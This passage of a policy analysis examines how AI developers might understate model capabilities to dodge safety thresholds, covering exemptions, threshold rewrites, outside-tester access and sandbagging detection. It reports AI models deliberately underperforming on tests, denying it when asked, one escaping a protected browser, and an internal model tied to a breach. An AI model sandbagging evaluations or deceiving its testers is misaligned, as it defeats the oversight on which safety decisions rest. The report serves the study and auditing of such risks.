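| 3 | 66 | 6 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 4 | 68 | 8 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | Yes | 2 | No |

With a moving reference, the provider could raise the score by ten points without an external evaluation, and the arithmetic would allow further increases. If a capability threshold corresponded to 65 per cent, the third release would cross it.

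A fixed reference is less burdensome than it looks in the table, because the provider can replace it after a full assessment. Once the second release has been fully assessed, it can serve as the reference for the third. Only the second and fourth releases then need external evaluation, and no exempt model is more than two points above a fully assessed one.

The conditions on reference models support the fixed reading. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of it. The last paragraph of Appendix 2.2 indirectly confirms this. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the model that relied on it. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its terms in light of its purpose of assessing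 and reducing systemic risks.

However, no clause explicitly prevents an exempt model from becoming a reference. A provider could argue that the exempt model met all of the Code's requirements, since external evaluation was never required for it. This argument is weaker, and the AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance. The Office would probably also notice a long chain of references, since providers have to justify the model's status in each report.

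The fixed reading still leaves some gaps. Models from before July 2025 can be references even if they never went through the Code's assessment, let alone an external one. This matters less as those models age, because few new flagship models will score as low as they do. A small, cheap model still might.

Small steps are also hard to measure. If two models each answer 200 different questions and score about 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 points. Using the same questions for both would reduce the margin, but the test could still easily miss a two-point step. With separate questions, the provider would need about 4,600 per model to cut the margin to two points. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, so a provider using a short test shouldn't claim that two models are equal just because the test can't distinguish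 them.

Unlike an ordinary threshold, this comparison gives a provider an incentive to seek a high score for the reference model as well as a low score for the new one. The provider could retest the reference model with the best current tools and spend less effort on testing the new model. The benchmarks must meet the Code's general standard for evaluations, which requires strong elicitation, but Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly require the same prompts, tools and token budget for both models. That requirement would be easy to add. An old benchmark could also hide progress, because if the reference model already scores 98 per cent, a stronger model can score almost no higher.

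### Releases without a timely safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually publishes safety test results. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card. The next day, OpenAI published its revised framework and promised in the announcement to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but lets the company decide unclear cases.

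Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. That is a reasonable argument for a shorter assessment, although OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. In May 2025 the company published GPT-4.1's results on a new web page covering topics such as harmful content and false statements. The results were not a full system card, and they covered the model's behavior more than whether it had dangerous abilities.

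Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later. The company told critics that it had already tested the model for safety and that it published model cards when models became generally available. Outside experts found that the first card lacked detail, and Google later published more. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AISI, had examined the model.

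In both cases the missing or late document was a public report, so neither shows that a company skipped its tests. One company avoided an expected disclosure by classifying its release as "not frontier", and the other did so by classifying its release as "experimental". The commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could penalise the companies. If the public can already use a model, an experimental label is a poor reason to delay a report on its dangerous abilities.

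### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was about safeguards. OpenAI had assessed the model and published a system card, as it had for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the earlier model to be below "High" in cybersecurity but treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the new model had reached that level.

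The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had then failed to apply all the safeguards its framework required, and argued that this breached the duty under SB 53 to follow a published framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The safeguards in question were those against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developer or sabotage safety research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had already noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered them.

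OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in its tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

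The wording partly supports both sides. In the table of thresholds, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column describing the risks of "High" cyber ability. The next column lists the safeguards, including those against misalignment, without repeating that condition. This favours the Midas Project, since a reader would look for requirements in the column that contains them. But a second table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading better.

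The complaint also has a problem unrelated to autonomy. The table requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" but only misuse safeguards for external deployment. Selling the model to the public would therefore not necessarily break the misalignment requirement, but using it widely inside OpenAI might.

California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed, so the complaint remains an allegation. If it was correct, OpenAI openly declared early that the threshold had been reached, then avoided some of the resulting obligations by how it interpreted a second condition that is harder to measure.

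In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document includes descriptions and examples of its cyber tiers but doesn't list required safeguards, and most of its loss-of-control tiers are marked as exploratory. A similar complaint would be harder to bring under this document because it contains fewer specific promises.

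### Which version does the rule measure?

A developer can sell one model under different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Testing only the more restricted product could understate what the other can do. The developer could also move customers from one to the other without further training, so the change would not trigger an assessment based on training compute.

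The Code's definition of "model" deals with this fairly well. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. Restricting one product therefore doesn't reduce the capability the provider must assess, although better safeguards may reduce the remaining risk. The provider must also describe how safeguards differ between the versions on sale.

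For the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, however, "model" means a single version. A provider might compare a restricted new product with a less restricted reference, making the new product look safer than it is. The Code's elicitation standard should prevent this. The third condition also covers looser safeguards. If a provider removed a filter and this could materially increase the risk, the new version would lose the exemption even if its score stayed the same.

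Under its framework, OpenAI measures capability with the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions, then considers safeguards separately. One trigger for a new review is a significant change in deployment conditions that makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable, so wider access can require a new review even if the model is unchanged.

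### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use its strongest model internally for months while selling a weaker one, so the public product may reveal little about the company's real capabilities. The internal model can still do damage. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, an unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

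Under the Code, a provider can rely on lighter tests during development until it prepares to put the model on the market. A model used only internally could stay in development for a long time, unless the Commission considers its work essential to a product.

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to significant internal agents if they substantially extend what its systems can do. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The company's newer legal framework is narrower, covering internal models only "in some cases" and for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires a developer to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight, so OpenAI's wording also looks narrower than the statute.

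OpenAI's practice has since become stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews reduce the chance that a model goes unassessed just because it isn't sold outside the company. But OpenAI runs the reviews itself, and SB 53 requires it to follow only the framework it has published under that law.

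### Good reasons for small and staged releases

Frequent small releases are normal in software. A developer may want to fix a bug, lower the cost of each answer or correct a model that flatters its users. If it released an update every month and each needed the Code's 20 working days of testing, one team would spend 240 days a year, almost a whole working year, assessing changes that mostly have little effect on risk. To avoid this, a developer might postpone safety fixes or save up improvements for one large release, which would be harder to assess.

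The Code doesn't require providers to repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid, and it lists staged access as a safety measure. A provider can start with vetted users, watch what they do and then admit more people. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities for a trusted-access programme. A small group of security professionals may find a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed, while the model is still easy to restrict.

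OpenAI handles frequent releases by running automated tests on every model its framework covers and occasionally doing deeper studies to check that those tests still work. This is sensible if the deeper studies come often enough. An automated test can become outdated as models learn to use new tools, and every update would then pass because of the same gap in the test.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer is making small releases to avoid a full assessment. The developer could make this easier to judge by publishing, with each update, the date of the last full assessment and the change in score since then. In the example above, it would report the fifth release as ten points stronger than the last fully tested model, instead of two points stronger than the fourth release.

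## What does the public record show about developers' own judgements?

No public evidence proves that an AI developer has deliberately understated a model's capability to stay below a threshold. Developers have several times treated a model as having reached a threshold before they were sure, which a company interested only in avoiding duties would not do. But they have cleared other models on evidence that outsiders couldn't check. Anthropic has also reworded two thresholds within weeks of judging that a model had not reached them.

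### Thresholds declared before the evidence was certain

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. An inconclusive test therefore led to the same safeguards as crossing the threshold. This removes much of the benefit of testing less thoroughly, although Anthropic still decided what counted as sufficiently far below the threshold.

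The declaration committed Anthropic to a lot of work. It had to run classifiers, AI models that check customers' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights. It offered outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic gave no total cost, but Anthropic (2026) later called the burden on its operations reasonable.

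Anthropic had some control over that burden because it interpreted the standard itself. Its policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and rejected stricter readings as disproportionate. That is sensible, since no filter stops everything, but a developer that decides what its own safeguards must achieve can make a declaration less burdensome.

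The safeguards did make misuse harder. Anthropic invited the public to try to get past an earlier version of the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. The released version used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer legitimate questions, so it may have been easier to get past.

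OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the system as "High" in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had to add monitoring and filters for biology, which presumably blocked some legitimate research questions, but it still launched the product. It took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

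OpenAI's declaration about GPT-6 Astra placed a heavier burden on the company. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

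OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In another assessment, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the computer.

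OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a flagged task stops altogether if the customer uses the model through OpenAI's API.

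OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. The declaration was not the only reason for these delays. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the breach at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

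The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are good evidence of caution because both were close cases. Outsiders would have struggled to disprove a claim that either model was below the threshold. But the companies also had safeguards ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations that began before Opus 4, and OpenAI had outlined its plans for biology a month before ChatGPT agent. A low result would have saved them the running costs of the safeguards, but not what they had already spent on development. The two cases therefore also fit the explanation that developers declare that a model has reached a threshold once they have the required safeguards ready.

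Astra fits that explanation less well, because OpenAI made its first announcement while some of its controls were still inadequate. However, the breach at Hugging Face had just drawn attention to OpenAI's safety practices. Astra's hacking ability was also so strong that customers would probably have discovered it themselves, so a false denial would have been risky.

### Models judged to be below a threshold

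When developers cleared models in 2025, they often published test results without explaining why those results were low enough. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored near the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still rated o3 below "High", without stating what result would have changed that rating.

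Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because it judged that the model didn't consistently or completely help with the hardest steps in making a weapon. The company published scores on six multiple-choice tests but didn't compare them with human scores. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones determined its decision.

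Cybersecurity reports also lacked passing scores. OpenAI's deep research system solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, and OpenAI judged this too low for "High". That may well have been right, since solving a puzzle is easier than attacking a defended network. But without a passing score, nobody could tell whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion at 80 or 90 per cent.

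Judgements about whether a model can do AI research are even harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It acknowledged that this ability was becoming difficult to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If Anthropic had concluded that the model could do this work, it would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so its judgement saved it less work than it might have.

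Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

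Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

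A developer can use several kinds of evidence to decide whether this has happened, some more trustworthy than others. Tests on fixed research tasks measure how well the model does them, and others with access to the model can repeat them, but they don't measure how much faster the whole company is working. Employees can estimate that speedup from experience, but they may misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and they have a stake in the company's success.

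A developer can also ask its own models to rate the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, by its own models' ratings, Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't check these figures without Anthropic's internal records, and a model might consistently rate its own contribution too high or too low. The figures also don't show whether the threshold has been reached, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace.

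The most important of these cases is Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* also states that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible only because the threshold requires more than significant help, and Anthropic had adopted the threshold's current wording two weeks earlier.

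### Changes to the thresholds

A developer can also stay below a threshold by raising it, which requires no change to the model or the test. Or it can make crossing the threshold less burdensome by weakening the safeguards that apply there. Anthropic publicly records such changes, so more is known about its revisions than about most companies'.

| Date | Anthropic's change | Its reason | Related model decision |
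|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Self-replication became a prompt for more testing, not an automatic trigger for safeguards | That level of ability did not require ASL-3 | None known |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" | Theft by a few employees adds little to the main risks | Released Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed the entry-level researcher threshold | Fixed capability levels had proved ambiguous | Cleared Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier |
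| 26 May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold changed from helping experts to replacing them | To match the threat more closely | Cleared Mythos 5 two weeks later |
| 8 July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown in research doesn't count as doubling progress | To identify runaway acceleration | None known |

Anthropic called its May 2025 change to ASL-3 minor. It argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal a model. Critics replied that the exemption might cover much of the technical staff, because it applied to people with access to systems that process the weights. They also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard in time for Opus 4, which would explain the timing, but nobody has proved this. The change made ASL-3 easier to meet and did not affect any measurement of Opus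 4.

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) found another change that made it easier to release Opus 4. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. The company told Lovely that the promise was outdated because a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely pointed out that the original promise also covered early-warning tests for ASL-4, which the new policy lacked.

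OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly before it released o3. It revised the triggers for assessment and reduced its four capability levels to two, "High" and "Critical", so that each level would lead to specific safeguards. This simplified the framework but removed the "Medium" rating, which OpenAI had given to o1 for biological and other weapons, so outsiders lost a public sign that a model was getting closer to "High".

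The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It argues that holding back alone would do little good if the danger already existed elsewhere. Critics objected that the provision could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

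Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay a model because of inadequate safeguards only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

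Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had not worked as planned. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, the company has usually released a stronger model.

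The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to understate its models' abilities, because reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. Acknowledging the incentive does not amount to admitting that the company acted on it, but it does mean that a leading developer considered the problem serious enough to help justify the rewrite.

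Critics of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy thought the company had abandoned its promises when they became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these included a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for this if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But one commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

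Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They preferred an honest admission to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Anthropic also began reporting regularly on the overall risk from its models, although it still largely judges its own progress.

I think the rewrite reduced the incentive to report a low score, but with a serious drawback. If Mythos 5 had reached the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic planned to extend protections like those of ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threats. The plan recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but only as a standard for the whole industry. Anthropic would therefore have gained fairly little by understating the model's ability, but the public would also have gained less from an accurate result than under a policy that required stronger safeguards.

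The change to the novel-weapons threshold itself is harder to defend as a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called it one. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new threshold, a model must let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

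If a model halved the time that a team of experts needs to design a weapon, but the team still needed a leading specialist, the model would probably have reached the old threshold but not the new one. Mythos 5 may have been such a model, given what Anthropic wrote about its effect on well-resourced groups. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for the change, since a threshold that covers any useful help to experts would apply to many ordinary scientific tools. But it changed the wording shortly before its decision on Mythos 5, which is a reason to ask what it knew about the model at the time.

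The July 2026 change to the research threshold raised it, but also made a crossing easier for outsiders to notice, since they can follow the overall pace of progress better than they can estimate what it would have been without AI. To see how the change raised the threshold, suppose AI progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold improvement a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. They would have doubled the pace, because 9 is 3 × 3, yet the threshold would not apply because overall progress had not sped up. Anthropic reasoned that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the contribution from AI.

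### What reviews of the test reports found

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the requirements in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described relevant techniques. The institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The three leading companies differed in how much they disclosed. Anthropic reported using a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its weapons tests and giving it five attempts at some virology questions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking puzzles. It also mentioned helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting, but didn't specify which tests used them. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts on cybersecurity tests. On its AI research tasks, it reported using either 43 runs of 45 minutes or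 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours either way.

The institute's comparison covers what developers reported, not how well they did the work. A company could list every technique but apply each one badly, or test carefully but publish nothing, though outsiders would then have no reason to assume the testing was careful. The public evidence is also uneven, because most of the criticism concerns the three companies that disclose the most. For example, critics can question whether five attempts at a virology question are enough only because Anthropic published that number.

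Developers sometimes report their own weak testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It also had not designed its tests in one field to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps. Because Anthropic disclosed these gaps voluntarily, deliberate concealment is less likely.

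### When inside and outside scores differ

In a few cases, someone got a much higher score on the same tests by eliciting more from the model or counting more attempts.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Each organisation's elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind later counted several attempts |
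| A set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |

The first case is the clearest comparison between a developer and an outside tester. Anthropic scored the next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on the same tasks, 0.03 above its score for Sonnet 3.6. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a difference ten times as large. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's figures could have seen which model was better, but would have badly underestimated both models' abilities.

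The gap is in the direction that a developer near a threshold would want, but it has several innocent explanations. METR specialises in this kind of test and designed the tasks, so it probably knew better how to set a model up for them. Anthropic may have kept a simple set-up to compare its own models, or had less time. It also used a public benchmark on which METR had already published a higher score, which would be a poor way to hide a model's ability.

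The other two cases are also weak evidence of intent. Google DeepMind changed how it counted attempts, which raised its own score almost fivefold. A company trying to keep the score low would not have made that change. Meta relied on weak tests to rule out dangerous hacking ability, but better tests did not show that the model was dangerous either, so its conclusion was right.

Outside results can also support a developer's judgement. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were uncertain, but it agreed with OpenAI that the model was below "Critical" for AI self-improvement. Two testers can still miss the same thing, especially if the outside one relies partly on information from the developer, as METR did.

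To show that a developer deliberately understated a model's capability, an investigator would need evidence of what the developer's staff knew, such as internal messages or a higher score they left out of the report. Differences between published scores can't show what the staff knew.

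## How much access does an outside tester need to catch an understatement?

The access an outside tester needs depends on how the developer made the understatement. If the developer tested the model too lightly, a tester can show this with little more than a large token budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Finding a deliberately hidden ability usually takes permission to fine-tune the model, and even then the methods are unreliable. To show that a developer left part of its training out of a compute total, a tester needs the company's records as well as the model.

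| Route to a low measurement | Access that would reveal it | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Helpful-only version, free choice of token budget and attempts, reasoning traces, the developer's own test results | Repeats the test with more effort and compares the scores |
| Deliberately hidden ability | Fine-tuning, reasoning traces, the model's internals | Tries to bring the ability back, or looks for signs of it inside the model |
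| Divided training | Compute logs, records of generated data, model lineage | Adds up all the computation that the law counts |
| Release treated as minor | The old and new versions, a list of changes, internal test results | Tests both versions in the same way |
| Tested version differs from the deployed one | A means of identifying the weights, deployment settings, retests after release | Checks that customers use the model that was tested |

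Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. A model's lineage is the record of which earlier models supplied its weights or training data.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. More of one part doesn't fully make up for less of another. For example, a tester who can only read a model's answers will struggle to find some hidden behaviours, even with the whole training dataset.

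With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and sees only what it writes. Charnock and colleagues also count access to helpful-only versions, reasoning traces and earlier training snapshots as black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives testers everything, including the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes. It also lets them choose exactly what the fine-tuning rewards.

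Token probabilities make some tests much more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70 per cent of the time. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 900 attempts to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points, but one who sees the probabilities can get it from a single attempt. The probabilities help less with a simulated break-in, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

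A developer can share information about its training data, deployment settings, safeguards and own tests. The information about its tests matters most for catching an understatement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance creates a record of what the company claimed, but a tester would need the full reports and transcripts to find a higher score that the developer had left out.

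Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, reasoning traces, snapshots, helpful-only versions, safety filters switched off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters |
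| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings used to run the model | Full test reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data, scaffold design |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the test results |

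The levels are one reading of what the EU's Code of Practice means by "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues based them on companies' public disclosures. They think developers could provide AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental, because nobody had piloted outside white-box testing on a closed model when they wrote.

Two of the suggested uses cause problems near a capability threshold. Whether a model can be released there often depends on the test result, so the release would qualify for AL3 even if the model was only slightly better than the last one. And if AL1 is enough for minor updates, a developer that wrongly calls a release minor also gives testers the least chance of showing that it isn't.

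### What outputs can show

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued against the black-box audits then usual for leading models. White-box access, in which they included fine-tuning, lets an auditor attack a model more effectively and study how it works. They also wanted "outside-the-box" access to the model's code, documentation, data and the developer's internal findings. Auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is weak evidence when the auditor had little access.

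*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that such access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model and shows how the system really behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

Black-box access can disprove a claim that a model is below a threshold more easily than it can confirm one. If a black-box tester gets a much higher score than the developer reported on the same test, that proves the developer's score was too low, without the tester having to look inside the model. But if the tester's score is also low, both may have missed the same ability.

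To catch an understatement caused by weak elicitation, a black-box tester needs a helpful-only version of the model, enough runs to rule out luck, and either the developer's scaffold or time to build a better one. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rate limits on ordinary customer accounts may prevent the tester from doing enough runs. Reasoning traces help the tester distinguish inability from deliberate underperformance.

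When a developer calls a release minor, the tester needs access to both the new version and the last fully assessed one. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, which lets testers keep using a model after a newer one replaces it. The developer could store the old weights and load them only for tests, which would cost much less than keeping the model on sale. Token probabilities can show a small improvement between versions that a few hundred right or wrong answers would miss.

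### Finding ability that has been hidden

Researchers have tried several ways to detect a model that someone has trained or instructed to hide its ability on chosen tests, and each needs different access.

| Method | How it works | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs | Look for implausible mistakes, or for scores that jump after a change of prompt | Black-box |
| Noise injection | Make small random changes to the weights and see whether the model improves | Grey-box |
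| Probes | Look for patterns in the activations that accompany deception | White-box |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on correct answers and see how much it improves | Grey-box |

Asking a model whether it is underperforming doesn't work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several models with 11 yes-or-no questions about this. One ordinary model falsely confessed on 3 questions and another on 6, while three others never did. On one question, three models that were hiding abilities denied it.

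Statistical patterns in a model's answers can reveal that it is hiding its ability, but only if it does so crudely. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small model that, when told to do badly on multiple-choice questions, chose answers mainly by their position in the list. Shuffling the options exposed this. According to the paper, a more sophisticated model could imitate an honest pattern of answers.

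Noise injection looked more promising at first. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random changes to its weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt a dishonest one's underperformance before they damaged its real ability. They measured the effect as

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

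A model whose score rises from 40 to 60 per cent has a ratio of 1.5. A simple classifier using only this ratio identified sandbagging correctly 96 per cent of the time, including on models it had not seen. The tester must be able to alter the weights but doesn't need to see them, so a developer could allow this test without handing over the model.

Adding noise also worked when nobody had told the model to underperform. Mistral Large, an openly available model, received a note warning that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved only 20 of 30 maths problems, but all 30 with some noise added. Tice and colleagues acknowledged that this was their only such case and that harder tasks might produce a weaker signal.

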